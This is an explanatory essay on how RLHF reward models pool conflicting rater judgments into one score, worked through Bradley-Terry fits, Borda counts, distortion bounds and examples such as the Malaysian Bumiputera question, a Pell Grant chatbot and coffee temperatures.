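# The cost of pooling conflicting values into one feedback signal

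## From many people's judgments to one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. People compare answers the model has written, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early and influential case at OpenAI, which hired about 40 contractors to judge answers and used their judgments to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

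Raters, the people who do the judging, do not all want the same thing. Developers usually merge the raters' labels into one dataset anyway and fit a single score to it. Many researchers want raters from more varied backgrounds. The counterargument is that more varied raters contradict one another more, and a single score handles contradiction badly.

### One pair through the pipeline

Malaysia grants certain privileges to Malays and other indigenous groups, together called Bumiputera. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a case where people within one country hold different and intelligible views. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the privileges should continue, and the chatbot drafts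 two answers. Answer A argues for keeping the privileges, and answer B argues for equal treatment.

A rater reads answers A and B to the same prompt and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons. A rater who would have chosen B may therefore never see this pair, and her view enters the data through her label on another, similar question. Much of the contradiction between raters is spread across different pairs, so nobody can see it by looking at just one.

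Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer's score for a given prompt would not change any prediction.

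Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

Loss = − average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The formula subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score, converts the difference into the probability that the rater would make that choice, and penalises the model more when that probability is lower. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

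Now suppose that a great many raters did label the Malaysian pair, and that the reward model could fit their labels exactly. The best gap between the scores of A and B is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A. Votes of 49 to 48 give A a lead of 0.02. Among Malay respondents alone, 73% supported the privileges, while among respondents from East Malaysia, 65% favoured equal treatment. If everyone else in each group chose the other answer, A would lead by about 1 in the first group and B by about 0.6 in the second. Only the raters differ between these three cases, but r(x, y) has no term for the rater. A pooled reward model is one that learns from many raters' labels with no record of who gave which.

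In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy, to produce answers with high reward. Reward alone would be a dangerous target, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this trade-off:

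new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started to increase the reward. The formula multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp(gap / β). A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Even the gap of 0.02 from the almost even split multiplies them by about 8 if β is as low as 0.01. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which uses β for the inverse of this quantity, makes the same general point that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy. Real training only approximates the formula, but the direction of the effect holds.

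Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula so that the ratio of new to old probability stands in for the reward, then fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. This removes the separate reward model, but DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and does not distinguish between different people's judgments in a pooled dataset.

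Comparisons no longer come only from people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the growing practice of having a language model rank the answers, sometimes under a list of written principles. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, leave open whether human preference data will matter less in future, but note that it is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

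### Hidden context and three kinds of disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information in cases like the Malaysian one "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model as input. They imagine a company that builds a college-admissions chatbot and collects feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Because the data don't record income, no one could use them to discover why.

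Hidden context has several sources, including the rater's identity. A rater may also know something that the model does not, or may be inconsistent. Developers also mix objectives. Anthropic's public dataset, for example, combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and merging the two parts hides which criterion is behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others.

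Their concept is deliberately wide, covering both lifelong convictions and accidental clicks. This makes it too wide for judging whether a broader group of raters helps. At least three things can put contradictory labels into the same data.

Value conflict is stable disagreement between raters who each know what they want. On the Malaysian question, for example, a supporter of the privileges and a supporter of equal treatment would probably each repeat their labels if asked again next month. "Value" here also covers non-political preferences, such as a settled taste for short answers over long ones, because they appear in the data the same way.

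Label noise is variation that the same rater would not repeat, or would withdraw on reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. These differences seem unlikely to reflect the rater's views about greetings.

When instructions are unclear, raters interpret the same label differently. Asked to pick the more "helpful" answer, one rater may look for information, a second for emotional support and a third for something to act on (the example is again from Ghafouri and colleagues). The user's request can also be ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues, and the other displayed a command prompt and asked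 what came next. Raters who disagree about which is better may have the same values but read the request differently.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More labels can average out label noise, provided that the errors do not all lean one way. Errors sometimes do lean one way, as in a set of harm ratings where Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent ones. Better wording can fix unclear instructions. Neither remedy resolves value conflict, where more labels would only measure the split more precisely.

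Asking a rater the same question again will expose much of the noise, but it won't reveal that she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative." Finding that out takes interviews or a comparison of how groups respond across many items. Some cases are borderline. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can look fair or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind that day. The two scores count as label noise under the definition above, but Ghafouri and colleagues think such unstable judgments still carry some information about what the rater cares about.

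Pooled data doesn't show why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that when three raters split two to one, the split may reflect a real difference in where people draw the line, or one person misreading the post. When only one rater judges each pair, the data can't show even that a pair is disputed. Standard practice treats disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues describe raters under this view as interchangeable, each giving a noisy estimate of one common truth. The method has worked well where raters largely agree, but on the Malaysian question there is no common truth to estimate.

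### Why developers and researchers want broader pools

A narrow pool is a group of raters with similar backgrounds and views, and a broad pool is one whose raters the developer has chosen to differ in both. The early pools differed from the public. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the published figures: about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were between 25 and 34, and 68% of the raters Anthropic hired were white. OpenAI had also selected its raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. It is harder to establish who does the rating today because developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their raters after 2022, according to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Xu and colleagues want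 developers to recruit raters as a careful survey would, starting from the population that the model is meant to serve.

Representation is the most familiar reason for doing so, and the Pell Grant example shows what can go wrong without it. Another reason is that one group may notice harms that another misses. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how people judge AI-generated images, women flagged more harm than men in every category, and they also flagged most of what men flagged. Non-White raters flagged 17 cases of bias that White raters did not. A flag is only a judgment, so a group that flags more isn't necessarily right more often. But a developer who never hears from non-White raters has no chance to consider those 17 cases.

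Legitimacy is another reason to recruit a broad pool of raters. If a model advises millions of people on contested matters, some of them will ask who gave its raters the right to decide its manners and morals. Coyne compares a representative group of raters to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions carry weight because of who its members are, even when a developer thinks them mistaken. He also points out that the reasons for diversity, and therefore whom to recruit, depend on what the raters are for. Raters who only extend the developer's own judgment to new cases don't need to be diverse. If raters are there to detect harms, the pool should include the people likely to suffer them, in whatever proportion is useful, whereas a legislature has to resemble the public.

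### The argument against

The opposing argument accepts most of this and objects to what happens to the labels afterwards. It runs as follows.

1. Raters from a broad pool disagree more often than raters from a narrow pool, and part of the additional disagreement is value conflict.
2. A pooled reward model has one number for each answer and no information about who rated it, so it cannot record that A suits one group and B another.
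3. Training produces a number all the same. It settles the conflict by some rule, and usually nobody chose that rule.
4. The outcome may be a worse guide for the policy than the labels of a narrow pool, whose raters at least wanted roughly the same thing.

How much more a broad pool of raters disagrees, and over what, has to be measured. It is almost a matter of arithmetic that one number cannot represent two opposed rankings, and Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning one that better engineering within the method will not remove. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a split among raters shrinks the gap between two answers' scores instead of appearing as uncertainty. A small gap could also mean that everyone found the two answers about equally good. For this reason, Chua and colleagues warn that a diverse group of raters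 can still produce a reward model with no diversity in it.

The comparison with a narrow pool is the contestable part, because whoever recruits a narrow pool also settles the conflict over the Malaysian question, perhaps without noticing, before any labels come in. The case for the narrow pool therefore has to be that a consistent signal from some people trains a better policy than a muddled signal from many. There are practical grounds for thinking so. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could brief the raters closely and answer their questions, which ought to reduce both noise and misunderstanding. According to Coyne, Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2022 and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller set that it had checked more intensively.

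Proponents of the argument suspect that the reward model resolves the conflict in one of three ways. It may give high scores to hedged answers, such as a paragraph on the Malaysian question saying that the issue is complex and that opinions differ. It may favor a compromise answer, which takes a definite position that few raters like best but few strongly reject, such as keeping the privileges but tying them to income. Or it may learn a rater-detecting shortcut, in which it infers from the text who is probably rating and predicts that person's taste. For instance, if Malay speakers and English speakers tended to give different labels, the language of the prompt could determine whether A or B scores higher.

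## What a single score learns when raters want opposite things

All three suspicions concern how a reward model handles conflicting labels. For a single pair of answers, a few lines of algebra show what the model learns by minimizing the training loss.

### One pair of answers

Suppose that a share p of the labels on one pair favour A, and write g for the score gap, r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average loss on the pair is

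Loss(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)

and its slope is σ(g) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope reaches zero, which happens when the model's predicted chance of a vote for A equals the share of votes that A actually got. Solving σ(g) = p for the gap gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a score gap of 0, a 60% majority gives 0.41, and a 90% majority gives 2.20. If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so there is no best value. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores in their analysis.

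When raters split evenly between A and B, the gap between the two scores is 0. This multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0), which is 1, so the policy keeps the odds the language model had before any rater saw its answers.

The model uses only the share p from the labels on a pair, and very different groups of raters can produce the same share. In one group, 100 raters lean mildly towards A, each choosing it 60% of the time and B otherwise. In another, 60 raters always choose A and 40 always choose B. Both groups give A about 60 labels in 100, which leads to a gap of 0.41. (With one label per rater, the second group gives A exactly 60 and the first might give it anything from 50 to 70, but a developer who sees a single total can't tell which group it came from.) The disagreement comes entirely from label noise in the first group and entirely from value conflict in the second. A third group,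 in which everyone has the same values but 40 people misread the prompt, would produce the same gap because of unclear instructions.

A second label from the same person would help. If each rater judged the pair twice, members of the first group would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, and members of the second group would repeat theirs every time. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem at an even split, where one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided between strong opposing preferences. They report that two comparisons per rater are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to recover the mix of rater types. But this requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, and a pooled reward model isn't given one.

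### Many answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, a single score per answer usually cannot match the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other in every pair. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but nine scores have only eight independent differences. The scores could match every share if the pool behaved like one Bradley-Terry rater, but a pool of people with opposed views generally does not.

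What the fit preserves is an average. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for one answer y gives a condition on its score:

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of the share preferring y to z

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This is the argument behind the theorem that the pooled score ranks answers by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

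A hypothetical version of the Malaysian case shows how far the average can differ from the results of individual pairwise comparisons. Suppose that 51 of 100 raters want to keep the Bumiputera privileges and 49 want equal treatment. They now rank answers A and B along with a third answer, C, which is a clumsier paraphrase of B's case for equal treatment. The first group ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

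| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 |

A beats each rival head to head, but B gets the highest score. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these shares puts B about 0.7 above A, so the reward model predicts that 67% of raters would choose B over A, when only 49% would. B leads because it beats C, a worse copy of B. Without C in the data, A would have led.

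Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates a problem that arises naturally with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number in the data depends far more on how the developer sampled the answers than on what people want. B overtakes A in this example only if raters agree that C is worse than B. If they were indifferent between B and C, B would score 0.495 and A would stay ahead.

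In the same example, voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. Voting theorists have long known about this weakness in the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the point to RLHF. If the 51 supporters of the privileges claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.49, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.51. Raters who see random pairs and don't know one another's views would find this hard to coordinate, but an organised group that knew how the developer used its labels might manage it.

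The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When scores are free in this way, an answer that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score. Lin and Brown (2026) use this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* to prove that a safety rule held by everyone survives pooling. But real reward models compute every score from one shared set of parameters, which can break this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report that if the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can reverse a unanimous preference. The weights that suit thousands of other comparisons may get that one wrong.

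### What happens to strength of preference

The Borda count measures how often an answer wins, but not by how much. Someone trying to serve a whole population might care more about average utility, where utility measures how much a person values an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked when the pooled score also ranks answers by average utility.

Under a mild technical condition, the pooled score ranks answers correctly by average utility if raters' deviations from each answer's average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. The answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half its comparisons with the lower one, and it also does better against every third answer. A tired rater's slips could meet these requirements, but value conflict rarely will, because some answers divide people much more than others do, and a rater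 who likes one answer for its politics will usually dislike an opposing answer for the same reason.

Their Pell Grant example breaks the condition. Suppose, as they do for illustration, that 80% of the raters come from high-income families. Answer G tells students about the grant, and answer N uses the space for other advice. The utilities here are invented:

| Answer | High-income raters (80%) | Low-income raters (20%) | Average |
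|---|---|---|---|
| G, with the grant | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| N, without it | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

G has the higher average value. But if each rater picks the answer she values more, N gets 80% of the labels and its learned score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The label from a high-income student who would gain 0.05 from N counts as much as the label from a low-income student who would lose 0.80.

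Fitting the score differently would not fix this. Suppose that high-income raters valued G at 0.10 and N at 0.60, while low-income raters valued G at 0.60 and N at 0.50. The labels would again split 80 to 20 for N, but now N would also have the higher average, 0.58 against 0.20. A method that uses only the labels must rank G and N the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons.

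They also show that the pooled score uses percentiles in place of utilities. An answer's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its percentile among all the answers the rater might have seen. An answer at a rater's 95th percentile contributes 0.95 whether it would change her life or only please her slightly more than the rest. Where her utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile scale compresses differences at the extremes, so intense likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

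In a small experiment that showed the effect, each possible answer had a position a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled a. From 0.8 upwards, half the population got a utility of 2a and the other half got 0, so the average was still a. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda count, which measures how often an answer beats a random rival, drops at 0.8. An answer at 0.79 wins about 89% of the time, but an answer at 0.9 wins only half the time. The score that ordinary training produced followed the Borda count closely and diverged from average utility above 0.8, where the population was split.

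#### Noise as a clue to intensity

So far each rater has always picked the answer she values more. Real raters waver, and they may waver more when they care less. Suppose each rater follows her own Bradley-Terry model, choosing G over N with probability σ(η × (her utility for G − her utility for N)). A higher η (eta) makes labels follow utilities more reliably. A rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if η is 1, and 99.3% of the time if η is 5.

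With the first set of invented utilities, the Pell Grant labels come out as follows:

| η | High-income raters choosing G | All raters choosing G | Score gap, G over N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 55% | +0.19 |
| 10 | 38% | 50.2% | +0.01 |
| 20 | 27% | 42% | −0.34 |
| No wavering | 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The pooled score gets worse at finding the answer with the higher average as raters become more consistent. When η is low, high-income raters who barely care choose G almost as often as N, so the minority's firm labels can affect the score. A developer who trains raters to be consistent removes some of this information about intensity along with the mistakes. Inconsistency carries that information only if it shrinks as the stakes rise. Accidental clicks that are equally likely on trivial and important choices don't show how much raters care.

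Halpern and colleagues point out that, even with only two answers and raters whose choices vary, the share of choices each answer receives determines average utility only if the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so two populations can produce the same shares but differ in average utility.

#### Whether intensity ought to count

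Whether losing the intensity of preferences is a fault depends on whose preferences are intense. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If the low-income students were replaced by a fifth of raters who passionately wanted the chatbot to insult a religious minority, and everyone else only mildly disliked the insult, the same arithmetic that favored the grant would recommend the insult. A rule that counted only how many raters were on each side would reject it.

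Average utility also assumes that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, and raters' comparisons can't show that it does. If raters could say how strongly they felt, those who wanted influence would have a reason to exaggerate. Elections count a passionate voter and a lukewarm one equally, and many people think that is right. Still, a developer who adds low-income raters so that the model will serve low-income users should know that the pooled score counts those raters' labels without weighing what is at stake for them.

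#### Two objectives in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied real labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained one ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, another on the harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful answer. They also checked how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

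| Reward model trained on | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the first model's judgment of helpfulness but lost much of the second model's caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this loss to withholding the criterion from the reward model, and they propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores (distributional preference learning). But the conflict in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, and the raters may well have shared the same values. A developer could resolve it by recording which instruction each rater had followed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of pooling opposed labels, but only weak evidence about pooling the judgments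 of people whose values differ.

### How much average welfare is lost

Knowing that the pooled score can pick the wrong answer leaves open how bad the choice might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio borrowed from voting theory, which they call distortion:

distortion = average utility of the best policy / average utility of the policy that training produces

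Distortion is the ratio of the best policy's average utility to the trained policy's, for the population on which the training method does worst. The best policy has to stay as close to the starting model as the trained one, so obeying a limit on drift doesn't count against a method. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that some possible population would get, on average, a quarter of the utility it could have had.

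Distortion compares a policy with the best single policy for everyone, so it leaves out any gain from giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) illustrate this gain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with two equally large groups, each of which values its own favourite answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. Any single policy gives the population an average of 0.5 and so has a distortion of 1, although giving each group its own favourite would double the average.

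Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, each rater follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with the same η for all, and the raters are a random sample of the users. (Their paper writes η as β, but this is not the β that limits the policy's drift.) These assumptions rule out sampling bias, too few labels and a badly fitted reward model, so any remaining loss comes from disagreement and from asking for comparisons.

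#### The loss that no method avoids

When each rater gives one label, every method has populations on which its distortion is at least about

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The factor is 1.08 when η is 1, about 2.5 when η is 5, and about 5 when η is 10. The proof constructs a population that splits 50-50 on average in every comparison. When η is 5, for example, about 4.8% of raters value a single answer A at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Each minority rater picks A 99.3% of the time. Each majority rater rejects A only 52.5% of the time, because she values the alternative only slightly more, and the two tendencies cancel exactly.

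Every answer therefore wins half its comparisons, so the labels don't distinguish A from the others. Yet A's average utility is 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of any other answer. A minority rater cares 50 times as much about the choice as a majority rater, but her labels lean only about 20 times as far from an even split because the logistic curve flattens. This is a strange population, in which nearly everyone is nearly indifferent, and the result shows only that a method can't rule such populations out.

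#### The loss that RLHF adds

RLHF does worse than this minimum in the worst case. If nothing limits its drift, the policy puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that for large η the resulting distortion is at least about η, twice the minimum, and at most about η²/4. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their setting. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) matches the minimum. It uses the comparisons directly, without first turning them into a score, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average. Reducing the comparisons to one score therefore adds to the loss that already comes from having only comparisons.

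They show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η when the policy has to stay near its starting model, as it does in practice. It can grow without limit if the developer pairs up answers in certain correlated ways. The construction needs three answers and a heavily skewed dataset. Suppose η is 10, one rater in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two answers at 0, and everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is then about 500 times B's.

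Now suppose that nearly all comparisons involve C, which appears at least 22,000 times as often as A or B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses very slightly less often because its few enthusiasts choose it reliably, so the pooled score ranks B above A. This ranking does harm only if the policy can't move to C, which most people want. That happens if the starting model writes A and B about equally often, and C so rarely that it would still be negligible after all the drift that training permits. Training can then only shift the policy between A and B, the two answers that the data describe worst, and it shifts the policy toward B.

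#### The reply

Developers don't usually collect a dataset skewed in this way, since raters generally judge answers that the model itself has written. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study that case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and reach a much milder verdict. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

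Their analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how extreme the scores can become. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model writes. In a representative range of drift limits, the distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. The logarithm limits the effect of moderate mismatches. An answer that appears 100 times as often in the comparisons as in the model's output has a log ratio of only 4.6. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best growth rate any method can achieve.

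The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ in what they treat as the normal case. A developer who collects fresh comparisons of the current model's answers is close to meeting the condition the reply depends on. A developer who trains on a public dataset of some other model's answers, or asks raters to judge texts written by people, may be far from meeting it. The reply's reassurance weakens as the starting model differs more from whatever produced the compared answers.

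*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* states in its lay summary that, with matching distributions, RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The paper's technical result is weaker, because it permits a loss that grows in proportion to η. RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best that comparisons allow, but that best may be low. When η is 10, even a perfect method can guarantee only a fifth of the best average utility.

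A developer also can't determine η from the pooled labels. As with the 100 raters, a 60% share can come from wavering raters with a low η or from firm raters who disagree with each other. To find out which bound applies, the developer has to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

#### Measured losses, and the pull of a narrow pool

Worst-case ratios are a poor guide to ordinary populations. Brodkey and colleagues measured the ratio directly on people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained policies on the comparisons, and checked the results against held-out ratings. Under NLHF, the worst-served group had an average ratio of 1.28, so it received about 78% of the utility that the best single policy for that group would have given it. A policy given each person's group memberships reduced the ratio to 1.08. It also did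 better for the worst-served group than the other methods they tested that ignored group membership. But preferences about coffee are very different from preferences about ethnic privileges, and the 1.28 figure is for NLHF, so it doesn't settle how much RLHF loses in practice.

They also proved that if nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, then a method with NLHF's guarantee for that group brings the group's distortion close to 1. Like-minded raters don't need to reveal how strongly they feel, because their comparisons already show which answer suits them best. To that extent, the theory supports the claim that a narrow pool gives a cleaner signal.

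But the ratio counts only the members of the group. In the Pell Grant example, a pool of only high-income students would lead the policy to N, and the ratio among those students would be a perfect 1. For the whole population, the ratio would be 0.58 divided by 0.46, or 1.26. The low-income students would get 0.10 when they could have had 0.90.

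## When pooling favours a compromise answer and when it favours the majority

The Borda count, which decides how a pooled reward model ranks answers, is known for rewarding compromise, but a small example gives a more mixed result. Halpern and colleagues describe it as choosing the answer that no group strongly objects to over one backed by a narrower majority. They also cite the classic complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. If the Borda count always rewarded compromise, adding varied raters would push a model towards the middle on every contested topic.

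### A majority that wins and then loses

Suppose raters compare three answers to a yes-or-no question: a firm yes, a balanced answer and a firm no. A share p of the raters ranks them in that order, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The balanced answer is a pure compromise, since every rater ranks it second.

A share p of raters prefer the firm yes to each of the other two answers, so its Borda count is p. The firm no has a count of 1 − p. A share 1 − p of raters prefer the balanced answer to the firm yes, and a share p prefer it to the firm no, so its count is the average of the two, which is always 0.5. The majority's preferred answer therefore wins, even if the majority is only 51%.

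If the options also include a weak answer that takes the same balanced position in rambling prose, everyone ranks it just below the balanced answer and above the view they oppose.

| Answer | Borda count, three answers | With the weak answer added | The same, if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm yes | p | p | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Weak balanced | not compared | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Firm no | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0.40 |

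Every rater prefers the balanced answer to the weak one, so adding the weak answer raises the balanced answer's count to (1 − p + p + 1) / 3, or 2/3. The firm yes's count doesn't change, because the two camps split over the weak answer as they do over the others. The balanced answer now wins unless one camp makes up more than two thirds of the raters. No rater's preferences have changed, and when p is 0.6, 60% of raters still prefer the firm yes to the balanced answer.

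Each additional weak answer raises the majority that a firm answer needs to win. With k weak answers, the balanced answer's count is (k + 1) / (k + 2), so five are enough for it to beat the answer favoured by an 85% majority. A weak copy of the firm yes would instead help the firm yes, which could then win with the support of 41% of raters, just as the clumsy paraphrase helped answer B in the earlier Malaysian example. These weak answers come from the starting model, which usually writes the answers that raters compare. If it writes mostly balanced answers of varying quality, the best of them wins many comparisons easily.

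The winning answer depends as much on how raters are split as on which answers are listed. One weak answer is enough to keep the firm yes from winning when a broad pool divides 55 to 45, but not when 90% of a narrow pool lean the same way. The suspicion about compromise is therefore partly right, since recruiting more varied raters can move the winning answer from a firm position to the middle.

Pooling favours a compromise answer only if raters prefer the middle to the opposing view. If one rater in five in each camp finds both balanced answers irritating enough to rank them last, the majority needs only 54% to win, instead of 67%. A developer can also remove the compromise answer's advantage unintentionally, by collecting several labels on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do this. Scores fitted to such data rank answers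 by how many head-to-head majorities they win, and the firm yes wins all of its comparisons with the support of 51% of raters.

Whether pooling favours the majority also depends on how raters give their labels. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) simulated two camps of 60% and 40%, each preferring one kind of answer and indifferent among answers of that kind. The trained policy gave the majority's kind when raters compared two answers at a time, but almost always gave the minority's kind when they picked one favourite from a longer list.

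The majority loses because its raters split their choices among the answers that suit them. Suppose 60% of raters are in the majority, and a list holds two answers that suit them and one that suits the minority. The majority's answers then get 30% of the choices each, and the minority's gets 40%. Fitting scores to those choices puts the minority's answer ahead by ln(4/3), or 0.29. In the simulation, the starting model wrote the majority's kind of answer 80% of the time, so the lists usually held several of them. By the paper's formula, any majority below about 66% then loses when raters choose one answer from four.

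The reversal also appeared in a working reward model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The simulated raters chose fuller answers written by GPT-4 over shorter ones by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. Yet a reward model trained on choices from lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Breaking full rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids the problem, because each rater in the majority ranks every answer of the kind she prefers above the minority's. The problem remains when a product records which of several suggestions a user clicks.

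### Lukewarm coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which pooling favours a compromise. Coffee temperatures run from −10 to 10. One simulated rater likes iced coffee, with a narrow peak in preference at −2.5, and the other likes hot coffee, with a wider peak at 2.5. For each comparison, the program picks the iced-coffee drinker with probability 2/5 or the hot-coffee drinker with probability 3/5, serves two cups at random temperatures, and records which cup won but not who chose it. A model trained on these records as if they were one person's choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

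The assumption of a single person is what causes the trouble. Imagine one drinker who likes both iced and hot coffee, in the same proportions, and dislikes everything between. Her choices would look quite different from those of the two specialists, as the formulas in the paper imply:

| Comparison | One rater with both tastes | Two raters with one taste each |
|---|---|---|
| Hot (2.5) chosen over lukewarm (0) | 96% | 57% |
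| Iced (−2.5) chosen over lukewarm (0) | 98% | 40% |

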